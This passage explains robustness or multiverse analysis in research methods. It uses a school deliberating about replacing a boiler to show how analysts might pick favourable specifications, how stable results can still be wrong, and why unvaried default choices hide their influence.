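Suppose the head teacher wants the boiler. After seeing the table, she says that parents alone were never a serious option, because the staff run the pool. Her argument may be good, but it removes exactly the four outputs against the boiler. Rohrer and colleagues warn that researchers who haven't registered their plans may decide which analyses are equivalent by looking at which ones support their conclusion. Linde and colleagues recommend having independent experts approve the list of versions before anyone runs them.

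An evaluator can still learn from the runs. Del Giudice and Gangestad doubted one of their inflammation markers because it barely matched the others, which they could see without looking at its relationship with depression. Similarly, if a quiz showed that parents had misunderstood a briefing, the evaluator could discard the briefing whichever way the parents leaned. If an output itself makes the evaluator reconsider a classification, the report should give the results under both the old and new classifications.

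Classifying choices early doesn't help if the classification is wrong. An evaluator might in good faith treat the three populations as samples of "the school community" and average their outputs, as one would with random samples of parents. The average would look legitimate, and the people left out of population A couldn't see that their inclusion mattered. Publishing all the outputs, including those the evaluator considers equivalent, lets a critic regroup them.

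Results can also be stable without being correct. When Del Giudice and Gangestad adjusted for fatigue, their six results were close together and all wrong, because the simulated data came from the other causal story. Population C's four answers about the boiler agree with one another, but so do population A's. Stability is also easy to produce by varying choices that hardly matter, such as by testing a thousand typefaces. Linde and colleagues imagine calculating the average of a billion observations a million times, each time leaving out one observation near the middle. The million results would be almost identical, but they wouldn't show how the decisions that matter affect the average.

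The hardest omission to notice is a choice that nobody thought to vary. Linde and colleagues found that published studies often relied on their software's default settings, without any sign that the researchers had considered alternatives. The school's deliberation might always end at nine because the caretaker locks up then. If a second evening would lower population B's share to 0.35, then the population is not the only thing that matters, but the table would not show this.

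A choice that made no difference in one test may matter in another. *Meta-analyzing the multiverse* examined studies that repeated the same experiments with different samples, and found that the effect of a given analytical choice was inconsistent across samples. So even if one school finds that the order of speakers doesn't matter, another school still needs to test it.

Several teams can design the process independently to find missing choices. Similarly, in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), at least five analysts worked separately on the data from each of 100 published studies. Teams that plan the school's deliberation from scratch will differ in ways that no single team would have listed, and each difference is a candidate for testing. The teams can still overlook the same problem. For example, five teams of adults might all schedule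 the meeting for after the youngest pupils' bedtime.
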